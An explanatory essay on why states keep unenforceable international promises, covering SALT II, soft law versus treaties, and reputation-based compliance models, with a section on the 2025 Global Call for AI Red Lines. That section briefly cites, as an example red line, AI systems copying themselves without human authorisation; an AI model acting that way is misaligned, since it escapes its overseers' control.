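# Reputation-based compliance, the choice of soft law over treaties, and nonbinding AI red lines

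## What does it mean to keep an international promise that no court can enforce?

States make thousands of written promises to one another on subjects such as weapons, trade, pollution and banking rules. Some are treaties, which bind states under international law, but many others are deliberately written to have no legal force. In either case, a court can rarely hear a complaint without the accused state's consent, and no police force can carry out a judgment. Governments often keep these promises anyway. Some scholars, who treat states as self-interested and roughly rational, explain this by what a state loses when it breaks a promise. The same reasoning now applies to artificial intelligence, where governments and companies have begun to sign statements, mostly nonbinding, about what AI systems must never do.

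A Cold War arms agreement shows how odd it can look to keep a promise that no court can enforce. On 18 June 1979 President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the agreement from the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be the most heavily armed types. Carter sent the text to the Senate four days later. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate. The Senate never returned to it, so SALT II never came into force.

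The United States and the Soviet Union both followed SALT II without ratifying it. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter announced in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev said much the same. Ronald Reagan's administration then ruled out ratification, but in May 1982 Reagan promised to do nothing to undercut the agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, and the Soviet Union again agreed. The arrangement lasted into 1986, although the treaty's terms expired at the end of 1985.

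The United States stopped observing SALT II after accusing the Soviets of cheating. In a May 1986 statement, Reagan said that American restraint had always required reciprocity and that the Soviets had not supplied it (Reagan Library, 1986). That November, the 131st B-52 equipped for nuclear cruise missiles landed at an air base in Texas, putting the United States over the treaty's lower ceiling. *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the country had abided by the treaty for seven years.

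The legal status of the promise changed while its text stayed the same. According to Reagan's report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance (Reagan Library, 1984), both countries had a legal duty until 1981 not to "defeat the object and purpose" of a treaty they had signed and might still ratify. Once Washington had made clear that it would not ratify, only a "political commitment" remained. The Soviets had been encrypting the radio signals from their missile tests, which made it harder for the Americans to check what they were testing. The report therefore classed this continuous practice as a breach of law before 1981 and as a breach of a political commitment afterwards.

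In his covering letter, Reagan dropped the distinction when he described the consequences. He wrote that Soviet noncompliance in general raised doubts about the Soviet Union as a negotiating partner. The letter is one side's account and doesn't prove what the Soviets did, but it shows a government holding a broken nonbinding promise against the other side in much the same terms as a broken treaty.

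### Treaties, soft law and mere politics

A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be legally binding under international law. Soft law is a written promise or rule that its makers do not intend to be legally binding but that still creates expectations about conduct. Purely political statements, such as a leader's remark in a speech about what the government means to do, fall outside even soft law.

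Treaties are fairly easy to distinguish from soft law, because states usually make clear whether they mean to be bound. Soft law is harder to distinguish from a purely political commitment. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) illustrates the difficulty with SALT II. Later adherence to the agreement could be called soft law, because negotiators wrote its rules to be binding, but it could equally be called a purely political commitment, because the United States had deliberately chosen not to ratify it.

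Guzman and Meyer propose a spectrum that runs from fully binding treaties to purely political positions, with soft law in between, gradually giving way to politics as commitments weaken. They reason that when only other states can enforce a promise, a government has, for practical purposes, promised whatever those states think it has promised. Those expectations come in degrees, so obligations do too. They compare soft law to the committee reports that the US Congress attaches to bills, which judges use to interpret a statute even though the reports aren't part of it.

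The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a nonbinding East–West agreement on security in Europe, falls somewhere in the middle of that range. Its signatories promised to announce military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops in advance. In the 1984 report, the United States accused the Soviet Union of giving inadequate notice of a large exercise in September 1981, and listed the complaint alongside alleged breaches of the treaty banning biological weapons.

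Some scholars use "soft" in another sense, for rules so vague that almost any conduct would satisfy them. Guzman and Meyer reject that usage, and it would cause confusion here because nonbinding promises can be precise (no more than 1,320 launchers) and treaties can be vague.

In *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983), the French jurist Prosper Weil objected to the idea of a spectrum, writing that obligations of this sort were "simply not law at all". During the 1960s and 1970s, majorities in the UN General Assembly had passed formally nonbinding resolutions, which some governments then cited as though they were law. Weil worried that if legal force came in degrees, a state could no longer be sure what it had consented to, and its lawyers could no longer tell it whether a given act was lawful.

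Weil accepted that a nonbinding text may sometimes influence states more than a binding one, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. His sharp line between binding and nonbinding texts is necessary for deciding whether a breach gives the injured state a legal claim. The Reagan administration drew that line for each item in its list of Soviet violations. The spectrum is more useful for predicting whether a government will keep its word, because breaking a nonbinding commitment still has consequences for the state. Guzman and Meyer also keep the line between binding and nonbinding in their definition. They deny only that all nonbinding commitments are the same.

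### Binding, and still without an enforcer

The basic rule of treaty law, known as *pacta sunt servanda*, is that states must keep their treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. The rule never applied to SALT II because that treaty never entered into force.

The rule establishes what a state owes but does not settle who will enforce the obligation. The International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no bailiff to enforce its judgments. Many treaties also lack enforcement tools that their drafters could easily have included. Guzman and Meyer point out that the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war has no dispute-settlement procedure of the kind routinely found in investment treaties, and that the Genocide Convention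 has no formal monitoring system. Where sanctions do exist, they tend to be mild and to provide no remedy for past harm. Under World Trade Organization rules, for example, a state that wins its case may withdraw trade concessions only up to the level of the harm it is still suffering. Guzman and Meyer say they know of no commentator who thinks international law is enforced strongly enough to produce as much compliance as the parties would want.

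International promises often lack a neutral judge as well as an enforcer. The United States took its complaints about SALT II to the Standing Consultative Commission in Geneva, a joint American and Soviet body with no neutral members, but made no progress. On two of its three charges, both about particular missiles, the administration called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous" and claimed only a probable violation. Other countries had one superpower's word against the other's. Guzman and Meyer argue more generally that without a disinterested adjudicator, the injured side cannot credibly show outsiders that the other party is at fault. This weakens any penalty that depends on outsiders' opinions, whether the promise is a treaty or soft law.

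### Compliance is not the same as effectiveness

A state complies with a promise when its conduct matches the promise, and the promise is effective if it changed that conduct. States often comply with promises that did not change their conduct, so compliance alone does not show that a promise was effective.

A state that already has fewer weapons than an agreed ceiling allows can comply by doing nothing. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*, one side's forces were below the SALT II limits and could have grown. The Reagan administration made a similar argument about Moscow in an August 1986 letter archived by the American Presidency Project. It judged that without SALT II the Soviets would not necessarily expand their forces much beyond the increases it already expected under the agreement. This judgment should be treated with some caution,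 because the administration had just abandoned the agreement and had good reason to belittle it.

There is a little evidence to the contrary. The United States exceeded the lower ceiling about six months after Reagan dropped the commitment, which suggests that the commitment had been restraining it. But one bomber is weak evidence, and exceeding the ceiling may have been as much a political gesture as a military need.

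A promise can also change a state's behavior without being kept. A government that promises to cut a pollutant by half and cuts it by a third has broken its promise, but the promise may still have led to much of that cut. So a high rate of compliance is, by itself, little evidence of whether promises matter. Measuring a promise's effect requires comparing what the state did with what it would have done had it promised nothing, which nobody can observe directly.

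### Two puzzles

According to rational-choice theory, a selfish state keeps a burdensome promise that no court can enforce because other states can leave it worse off for breaking it. They can withdraw their own cooperation, punish the violator, or trust it less in later deals. Legal obligation can't explain compliance with SALT II, which the US government itself said was not law after 1981. Nor can it fully explain compliance with treaties, since they have little enforcement behind them.

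That answer makes it harder to explain why states often choose soft law over treaties, even on matters of great importance to them. If a state loses more by breaking a treaty than by breaking soft law, a treaty is better for holding the other side to its word, and states that want cooperation should nearly always choose one.

Guzman and Meyer make the problem clearer by comparing states with firms. According to the Coase theorem in economics, parties who can bargain without cost will agree on the terms that give them the largest joint gain, and divide that gain through the price. Suppose the United States wants stricter environmental standards than Mexico does. The two will keep raising the standard as long as the United States is willing to offer more, perhaps in concessions on another subject, than Mexico demands for going further. Two companies that had reached such a deal would sign an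 enforceable contract so that each could rely on the other. Guzman and Meyer remark that it would be surprising to find General Motors and its major suppliers working from a written agreement that no court would enforce. Firms do sign nonbinding letters of intent, but usually on the way to a contract, whereas states often end their negotiations with the nonbinding text.

Governments that complain about weak enforcement regularly turn down binding treaties when they are available. Guzman and Meyer doubt that any single theory can explain this, and they offer four. One is that penalties for breaking a treaty deter breaches but also destroy value, so states sometimes prefer weaker deterrence with smaller losses.

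### AI red lines

An AI red line is a stated prohibition on an AI behaviour or use that the signatories regard as unacceptable in all circumstances. The phrase came into wide use on 22 September 2025, when a group of civil society organisations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) during the UN General Assembly. The nonprofits French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as have more than 90 organisations, including the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. The Call is a petition urging governments to commit to red lines, so its signatories promise nothing about their own conduct.

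The organisers leave the exact prohibitions to scientists and diplomats, but they give examples of two kinds. Some cover how people use AI, such as a ban on governments letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Others cover how AI systems themselves behave, such as a ban on developers building a system that can copy itself without human authorisation.

A government decides how many bombers it equips with cruise missiles, so if it breaks a ceiling it has generally chosen to. A developer has much less control over everything a model might do, so a company could sign a behavioural red line in good faith and break it by accident. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that developers should have to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the lines, but concedes that for many current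 language models they probably cannot.

The Call asks for an international agreement on red lines that are operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers' answers to common questions describe this enforcement as a binding treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that verifies compliance. That would be much more enforcement than most existing treaties have.

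Their suggested steps for 2026 are much more modest. They hoped that by the end of the year either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or willing ministers would issue a joint statement to open talks on a treaty. Neither would itself set binding red lines, and the ministers' statement would be soft law at most.

As of early December 2026, no agreement meets the Call's terms. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Two days earlier, a narrower conference in Geneva on AI weapons had closed without opening treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final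 report, and that the states agreed instead to work on an "instrument" whose legal status they left open.

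## How do reciprocity, retaliation and reputation make a selfish state keep its word?

Andrew Guzman, co-author of *International Soft Law*, gives the fullest rational-choice answer in his book *How International Law Works* (2008). According to Geisinger and Stein (2008), in *Rational Choice, Reputation, and Human Rights Treaties*, he assumes that states are rational and self-interested, that they know what they want, and that no treaty changes what they want. His states don't care how other states fare and place no value on obeying the law for its own sake. A rule's legitimacy doesn't sway them, and their officials don't comply out of habit.

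Few governments are purely selfish, but the argument doesn't need them to be. If even a purely selfish state would keep a promise that requires a sacrifice, we can explain compliance without assuming that states respect the law. Many international lawyers do assume this. They think states feel obliged to follow the rules, and they expect compliance by default. Realists, who explain international politics by power, expect states to comply only when it requires no sacrifice or when a powerful state insists. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, reads Guzman's book as an attempt to justify something like the lawyers' optimism by assuming only self-interest.

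Even selfish states will readily follow much of international law. Once countries have agreed which routes aircraft will fly, no airline gains by flying into oncoming traffic, so the rule only has to make clear who goes where. Guzman calls these easy games. In a hard game, each state would do better by cheating while the others comply, so a promise is useful only if a state loses something by breaking it.

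Guzman identifies three such losses. Reciprocity is the withdrawal of one's own cooperation under an agreement because the other side has broken it. Retaliation is a punishment outside the broken agreement, such as a trade embargo, that also costs the state imposing it. A reputation for compliance is what others believe about how likely a state is to keep its promises when keeping them is costly, and a violator may lose some of it. On this theory a state complies when

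gain from violation < reciprocal loss + retaliatory loss + reputational loss.

In the book's wording, as quoted by Thompson, a state complies if the reputational gain from complying exceeds the net gain from a violation, leaving reputation aside. This is the same inequality with two terms moved to the other side so that only reputation remains on one side.

### The repeated game

A state that cheats usually gains at once, while the losses come later and only if somebody finds out. Thompson credits Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) with the idea that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation between selfish parties, and Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) with the idea that concern for reputation gives states a reason to comply when others know of violations. Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs repeatedly played a game called the prisoner's dilemma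 against each other. The example below uses his payoffs.

Two states have an agreement, and in each period each of them either cooperates or cheats.

| | The other state cooperates | The other state cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A state that cooperates gets** | 3 | 0 |
| **A state that cheats gets** | 5 | 1 |

A state scores higher by cheating whether the other side keeps its word (5 instead of 3) or cheats (1 instead of 0). So if the two states meet only once, both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping their word.

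Now suppose they meet every year with no fixed end. Both cooperate until one of them detects a breach, and after that both cheat for good. The discount factor, d, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives today to a payoff one year later. With d = 0.8, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.4 today, and the same payoff the year after is worth 1.92. The chance that the other side detects a breach is q.

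A state that cheats gains 5 − 3 = 2 straight away. If the other side finds out, the cheat gets 1 instead of 3 in every later year, which is a loss of 2 a year starting next year. The present value of that stream is 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on, which adds up to 2d/(1 − d). The loss arrives only with probability q, so cooperation holds when

5 − 3 ≤ q·d·(3 − 1)/(1 − d).

If detection is certain (q = 1), this reduces to d ≥ 0.5. If d is 0.8, the loss from a detected breach is 8, and a one-in-four chance of detection is enough, because 0.25 × 8 = 2. Planning to cheat every year until the other side notices doesn't help a state, because the same condition applies.

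| Discount factor | Loss from a detected breach | Lowest chance of detection that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 0.11 |

Patience and monitoring can partly substitute for each other. When d is below 0.5, even perfect monitoring cannot keep the state compliant, because a state that cares so little about the future loses less than 2 when the agreement collapses.

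The threat in this game is believable because the injured state does better by carrying it out. Once the other side is cheating, a state gets 0 if it keeps cooperating and 1 if it cheats too. The threat also depends on the game having no known end. If both sides knew which year was the last, neither would have a reason to cooperate in that year. Neither would then have any future cooperation to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first.

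Deterrence often doesn't require ending cooperation forever, though. Suppose cheating is always detected and the injured state suspends cooperation temporarily. With a one-year suspension, the cheat loses 2d, which is always less than the 2 it gained. With a two-year suspension, it loses 2d + 2d², which is enough to deter cheating whenever d is at least about 0.62. States with a d of 0.8 could therefore resume cooperation after two years and still deter cheating. A shorter penalty is useful when an accusation may be wrong, as with the missile charges under SALT II that the US government itself called only probable.

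Guzman's own illustration is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. He assigns 100 to each side if both comply and 80 to each if both violate. A side that violates alone gets 200 and leaves the other with −50. These are invented numbers, meant to show the shape of the problem, but they fit the same formula. The gain from cheating is 100, and the collapse of the treaty costs only 20 a period. Even with certain detection, d would have to be at least 0.83. At d = 0.8 the collapse costs the violator 80, so reciprocity falls 20 short, and retaliation and reputation would have to make up the difference. (A big enough gain would swamp all three.)

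Still, in a passage that Geisinger and Stein reproduce, Guzman calls reciprocity "perhaps most important" among the superpowers' reasons to comply. Reciprocity suited their situation because each could resume the arms race if the other did, and there was no other party to the treaty whom this would harm.

### Reciprocity among many parties

Most of that changes when an agreement has many members. Suppose ten countries share the same air, and each can make a pollution cut that costs it 2 and benefits every country, itself included, by 1. If all ten cut, each has a net gain of 8. If one country stops cutting, it saves 2 and loses 1, so its net gain rises to 9, while each other country's falls to 7.

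If one of the other nine countries stops cutting in reply, the violator loses 1, but so does each of the eight countries still complying. The country that replied gains 1, so "reciprocity" is also a convenient excuse for a second defection. If all nine stopped, the violator would lose its whole 9, but each of the nine would lose 7. In the two-state game, the injured side was better off withdrawing its cooperation, but here the injured states would give up most of what the agreement brings them, so a violator may reasonably doubt that they would do it.

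Reciprocity is hard to sustain in a large group when members can't exclude a violator from the benefits, as with cleaner air. It can survive in a large trade agreement because countries can raise tariffs against one member and leave the others alone.

Human rights treaties are an even harder case, because the promises concern how each government treats its own people. If one government tortures prisoners, another can't sensibly respond by torturing its own. Geisinger and Stein make this point, as does Thompson, and Guzman accepts it. Withdrawing compliance would badly harm people who had no part in the dispute without affecting the violator.

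### Who pays for retaliation

Retaliation can be aimed more precisely, since a state may choose any punishment that hurts the violator. But it also hurts the state that imposes it. A country that imposes an embargo loses exports, and one that takes military action loses far more. Guzman thinks these losses are often so large that the threat of retaliation isn't credible.

When a breach injures many states, each is also tempted to free-ride, meaning to enjoy a benefit while others pay for it. Suppose a breach costs each of ten states 3, and sanctions that would stop it cost 5 to impose. Together the ten would save 30 by spending 5, but no single state will spend 5 to save 3, and each would prefer that another state impose the sanctions. Thompson calls this the sanctioners' dilemma.

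He thinks Guzman gives up on sanctions too soon. His model has three players: a state tempted to break the rule, a powerful state that might punish it, and a third state standing in for the rest of the world. The tempted state complies if it expects sanctions that would hurt it more than compliance would. Its choice therefore depends on whether the powerful state would really impose them. That in turn depends on the material losses the powerful state would suffer from imposing sanctions, and on the political damage it would suffer if the rest of the world saw the punishment as bullying and opposed it.

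For example, if a powerful state would lose 8 from a breach and 5 from imposing sanctions, it will impose them alone and let everyone else free-ride. If international opposition would add 4 to the loss from sanctions, bringing it to 9, the state will let the breach pass unless it can buy other governments' support for less than 3, the difference between the 8 it would save and the 5 it would spend on sanctions. Those governments weigh the risk of backing sanctions that turn out to look unlawful against the risk of offending a country they rely on for trade or aid. Support is safer for them when the rule is clear and the breach is obvious.

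Thompson adds that if a powerful state lets one violation go unpunished, others may follow, and it could lose the whole arrangement. Punishing the violator therefore protects the state's own later gains from the rule. Keohane had argued that states obey the rules of international regimes partly because such regimes are hard to rebuild, and Thompson applies the same reasoning to the decision to punish.

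This account of how retaliation could work in a large group is convincing but demanding. It requires a state with enough at stake to bear the burden of retaliating for everybody, and enough standing that others won't resist. There may be no such state when the violator is itself the strongest in the system. The model is also of little help in explaining compliance with agreements where a breach does little harm to other states. Geisinger and Stein consider it highly unlikely that states would use sanctions to enforce a human rights treaty they had signed with the offender. They class the sanctions that governments imposed on South Africa under apartheid as enforcing general human rights norms, not the terms of a treaty it had joined.

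### Reputation as collateral

In large agreements, then, Guzman relies mostly on reputation. Thompson quotes him as writing, "What remains is a reputational concern". Rachel Brewster, a lawyer and political scientist who doubts that reputation has so much effect, describes his view with a metaphor from lending, in which states use law to put up "reputational collateral". A borrower who pledges a house can get a loan that a bare promise wouldn't secure, because the lender knows what the borrower would lose by defaulting. Similarly, a state that makes a legal commitment puts at risk other governments' willingness to believe it next time.

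A lender can seize and sell a house pledged as collateral, but when the collateral is a state's reputation, the injured state can't collect what the violator loses. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, stresses that such a loss brings the other party little or no offsetting gain.

An example shows how breaking a promise damages a state's reputation. Suppose other governments think there is an 80% chance that a state is reliable, meaning that it keeps 95% of its costly promises, and a 20% chance that it is unreliable and keeps only half of them. They therefore see an 86% chance that it will keep its next promise. Then it breaks one. An unreliable state breaks promises ten times as often as a reliable one, so the breach is strong evidence that the state is unreliable. The other governments' estimate of the chance that it is reliable drops to about 29%, and their estimate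 of the chance that it will keep its next promise drops to about 63%.

A third country is now considering a deal with that state. The third country gains 10 if the state keeps its side of the deal and loses 20 if the state does not. The breach lowers the deal's expected value from 5.8 to about −1.1. The third country will refuse, ask for a concession worth at least 1.1 in advance, or insist on inspections it would not have required before. In each case the old breach hurts the violator in a negotiation that may have nothing to do with the old agreement.

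The third country in this example is looking after itself, and it would do so even if it had no sympathy for the original victim. The great advantage of reputation over retaliation in a large group is that nobody has to punish the violator, a task each state would rather leave to the others. It also doesn't require anyone to end an agreement that still works for the remaining members.

Reputation can also rise. If the state in the example had kept its promise when that was hard to do, the chance that it was reliable would have risen from 80% to about 88%. Keeping an easy promise, such as one to do what it was going to do anyway, would have left the chance at 80%, because an unreliable state would have kept that promise too. This is why the definition of reputation refers to promises that are hard to keep.

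Scholars disagree about how far the reputational damage from a violation extends. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, an article in the Washington University Global Studies Law Review, says that rationalists usually measure the damage by what a state loses when others exclude it from future treaties, and proposes that a violation may also mark the state as a security threat. Guzman and Meyer likewise allow that a lost reputation may change how other states treat the violator today, as well as affecting later agreements. By contrast, Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that the effects of reputation are weaker and more complicated than the standard view suggests.

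Geisinger and Stein object that Guzman uses reputation to explain why states keep promises but not why they make them. In his theory, a state signs a treaty to get cooperation from others. That doesn't explain why a government that wants to go on using child labour would sign a ban on it, since it gains nothing from the other parties' compliance and its own would be expensive. They conclude that reputation must also influence the decision to sign, because governments seek the esteem of other governments. That seems right for human rights treaties, and it means a state may win approval as soon as it signs, while the damage to its reputation from breaking the promise comes later or not at all. The objection is weaker for arms control or trade, where each side plainly wants something from the other.

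### What sets the size of the reputational loss

In a 2002 article, *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law*, Guzman named four things that determine how much reputation a violator loses: how serious the breach was, why the state committed it, who knows about it, and how clear the obligation and the breach were. All four seem to matter because they affect how much other governments can learn from the breach about whether the state will keep its next promise.

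A serious breach reveals more about a government's reliability than a small one, because even reliable governments miss deadlines and file reports late, but they rarely build a hundred forbidden missiles. A serious breach also shows potential partners how much they could lose, so they have reason to be careful even if they think a repeat is fairly unlikely.

The reasons for a breach matter because some circumstances would lead almost any state to break its word. In the same example, suppose an emergency would lead even a reliable state to break the promise 40% of the time, while an unreliable one still breaks it half the time. A breach then lowers the chance that the state is reliable only from 80% to 76%. Governments therefore have an incentive to offer excuses, and the best excuse is that the other side cheated first. When Reagan dropped the SALT II limits in 1986, he cited Soviet violations.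 If other governments believed him, they had little reason to think worse of American promises, because he had made compliance conditional on Soviet restraint from the beginning. Reciprocity and reputation are connected because a state can retaliate for a breach without losing credibility only if others accept that the breach happened.

Reciprocity depends on the chance that the partner detects cheating, which was q in the repeated game. Reputation also requires third countries to hear of the breach and believe the accusation. When outsiders have only one government's word against another's, as they did over SALT II, a violator can lose its partner's cooperation and still keep most of its reputation.

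States can design agreements to include monitoring and dispute-resolution procedures, which Guzman (2003) notes help to identify and publicise violations. A hearing also lets the accused state test the charge and defend itself. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in a passage quoted by Brewster (2013), argue that for this reason, a violation found by legal review does more damage to a state's reputation. Legal review can presumably also clear a state that did nothing wrong.

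Whether other governments can identify a breach depends on how clear the promise was. A state that promised to deploy no more than 1,320 launchers has clearly broken its promise if it deploys 1,321, but a state that promised to show "restraint" can argue for years about whether it did. In the running example, if the evidence leaves other governments thinking it equally likely that the state broke or kept its promise, they would put the chance that it is reliable at about 58%, compared with 29% after an undoubted breach. Thompson cites Guzman's own conclusion that such uncertainty will lead some states to breach when they would otherwise have complied.

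Governments may also disagree about whether an obligation exists. This happens most often with customary law, the unwritten rules that states come to regard as binding through general practice. Geisinger and Stein report Guzman's view that breaking such a rule harms a state more when more governments believe the rule is law. The legal form of a written promise may have a similar effect. In the 2003 paper, Guzman assumes that violating a treaty harms a state more than violating soft law, other things being equal, but this assumption needs evidence.

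The same breach can hurt one state much more than another, because states differ in how much they need a good reputation. Guzman acknowledges that a pariah state has little reputation left to lose, and that an aggressive state that doesn't expect to rely on its promises has little reason to protect its reputation. A government may also care more about looking tough, or about standing by an ally, than about looking law-abiding. Thompson lists these exceptions and finds the theory more pessimistic than it is usually thought to be. Guzman himself claims only that reputation works at the margin, "putting a thumb on the scale in favor of compliance".

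## Does one broken promise damage a state's whole reputation?

A broken promise can hurt a state in unrelated negotiations only if other governments treat its record on one subject as evidence of its reliability on others. In what Downs and Jones call the traditional view, each state has a single reputation for keeping its word. They found no detailed justification for this view in the literature, so they suggested two and rejected both.

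The same state is often reliable about one treaty and unreliable about another, even within the same field. This is evidence against the view that reputation reflects a state's underlying character, such as the ideology of its leaders, because a state would then keep roughly the same share of its promises on every subject. Another view is that a state builds a good reputation because it is useful. But such a state might try harder on some subjects than on others. Its partners would be foolish to ignore the difference, so it would have several reputations even if it wanted a single one.

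### Separate reputations for separate subjects

Downs and Jones base their theory on the reasons states break promises. They borrow three from Abram and Antonia Chayes, scholars of treaty compliance: vague treaty language, a state's inability to do what it promised, and unforeseen social, economic or political change. All three affect some agreements much more than others. Policing the trade in endangered species, for example, is far harder for the United States than for Switzerland, because the United States is much larger and has much more traffic across its borders. A recession may lead a government to miss its loan repayments without changing how it treats prisoners. If other governments know what caused a breach, they need to worry only about agreements that the same cause could disrupt.

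The damage to a state's reputation also depends on how much it valued the agreement it broke. Suppose a state gains 5 a year from a fishing agreement and 50 from a military alliance, and a crisis adds 8 to the burden of keeping each. The state drops the fishing agreement but stays in the alliance. Its allies have no reason to worry, because a state that gives up something worth 5 may still keep something worth 50. If it had abandoned the alliance, its fishing partners would have had good reason to worry.

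Downs and Jones use this to explain why some embarrassments do little harm. When a few Haitian security men turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a UN mission, an American policy maker lamented the damage to his country's credibility. But nobody needed to reassure Germany, because no German official had ever thought that Washington valued its commitments to Haiti and to Germany equally. Similarly, when the United States fell behind on its UN dues while paying its NATO bills, officials at each organisation judged it by the payments that concerned them.

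Governments sometimes respond to a breach on one subject by withholding cooperation on another. Downs and Jones think this is usually coercion rather than evidence that a state has a single reputation. A government that has lost trust in a state will protect itself where the next breach would hurt it most, while a government that wants to force a change will withhold whatever the violator most wants. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over human rights, but did not threaten to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements at the same time. In the compliance condition, coercive threats like these count as retaliation.

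Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, replied that separate reputations redistribute the incentive to comply. If only a state's conduct in trade affects its trade reputation, each trade dispute counts for more, because good behaviour elsewhere can't make up for a breach. He also thought complete separation implausible. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, reports that Guzman's 2008 book compared the damage from a breach to ripples on a lake, which weaken as they spread. Guzman expected the damage to spread because a state that breaks one promise probably cares less about the future in general.

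An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer matters. A state expects to gain 60 from future trade deals and 10 from future environmental deals. If it has a single reputation, any breach lowers the value of all its future deals by 10%. If it has a separate reputation for each subject, a breach lowers the value of future deals on the same subject by 20% and doesn't affect deals on the other subject. The 20% reflects Guzman's point that each act counts for more when reputations are separate. If the damage ripples between subjects, the breach also lowers the value of deals on the other subject by 5%.

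| | Loss from breaking a trade promise | Loss from breaking an environmental promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Single reputation** | 7 | 7 |
| **Separate reputations** | 12 | 2 |
| **Separate reputations with ripples** | 12.5 | 5 |

If the state would gain 10 by breaking a trade promise, the risk to a single overall reputation won't stop it, but the risk to a separate trade reputation will. If it would gain 4 by breaking an environmental promise, separate reputations won't stop it unless the damage spreads to other subjects. Even a weak spillover matters a lot when it reaches a much more valuable subject.

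Brewster doubts that reputation can do much for agreements on shared goods such as a stable climate, though Guzman thought it especially useful there. If a country missed its targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, shutting it out of the next climate treaty would do more harm than the breach. The other members might do better to offer it aid or easier terms. In the example, the violator would then lose nothing on environmental deals and only 3 from the effect on trade, so it would break its promise to gain 4.

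Breaking a promise in one area may even improve a state's reputation in another. Brewster imagines voters electing a Green Party that breaks a trade agreement because the agreement restricts environmental regulation. Other governments would trust the country less on trade and more on the environment.

Separate reputations also protect strong states better than weak ones. A government that cheats a small trading partner gives its large partners little reason to worry, since they know it values them more, but if it cheats a large partner, all the smaller ones have reason to worry. Downs and Jones find this disconcerting because strong states need the protection least. The pattern holds for trade deals and alliances, where a state can cheat one partner at a time, but not for shared goods, where any breach affects all members. They expect reputation to help most with trade and security agreements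 and least with environmental and human rights agreements.

New states and new regimes are the main exception. They have no separate record on each subject, so other governments have to judge them on whatever they have done so far. Potential partners also tend to test them on minor agreements before trusting them with major ones. Newcomers therefore have a strong reason to keep even small promises, though Downs and Jones expect this effect to fade as a newcomer's record grows.

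### Whose reputation is it?

A state may last for centuries, but the people who decide whether it keeps a promise usually leave office within a few years. Brewster argues that they therefore don't take into account all the harm that breaking the promise would do to the state's reputation.

Suppose that if a state breaks a promise today, it will lose 1 unit a year indefinitely, starting next year. With a discount factor of 0.8, that loss is worth 4 units today. A government that expects to leave office in two years, and doesn't care what happens to its successors, counts only 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. One that expects to stay for eight years counts about 3.3. If breaking the promise would gain the state 2 units immediately, only the government with two years left would break it.

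Brewster makes this argument against reputation, but it also applies to reciprocity. In the repeated game, the state loses 8 from a detected breach, but a government with two years left would count only 2.88 of that loss, so deterring it would take a 69% chance of detection instead of 25%.

A government's time horizon also changes. An American president may care more about the country's reputation in the first year of a term than in a re-election year, and a dictator facing a revolt may care much less than a secure one. Gerhard Schröder governed Germany from 1998 to 2005, but he couldn't count on lasting that long, since most commentators expected him to lose in 2002. Parties outlast their leaders, which lengthens the horizon somewhat, but they also need to win elections.

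A similar problem arises within a state. *State Reputation as a Public Good* treats a state's reputation as something its domestic interest groups share. A steel industry that wants an illegal tariff would get most of the benefit, while every exporter and every ministry that negotiates abroad would bear part of the damage to the state's reputation.

Brewster also asks how far foreign governments hold a new government responsible for what the old one did. Her example is the detention of terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay, which many commentators thought had damaged the United States' reputation for keeping the Geneva Conventions. If observers blamed the Bush administration's policy views, a new president with different views could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed what American voters would tolerate, repair would take several elections. If they blamed a constitution that gives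 presidents so much freedom in wartime, repair would require constitutional change or a long record of restraint.

The last possibility deters least, although it sounds like the most severe penalty. If other governments are convinced that a state keeps only 70% of its promises, whoever is in power, they will still expect 70% after its next breach or its next act of good faith. The state's reputation then predicts its behaviour without influencing it. In a later essay, *Reputation, Self-Esteem, and Competitive Rewards*, Brewster (2021) suggests that the United States may be acquiring a reputation of this kind, as "erratic", because its policies change so much between presidents. She therefore doubts that rejoining the World Health Organization under President Biden did much to restore other governments' confidence in American reliability.

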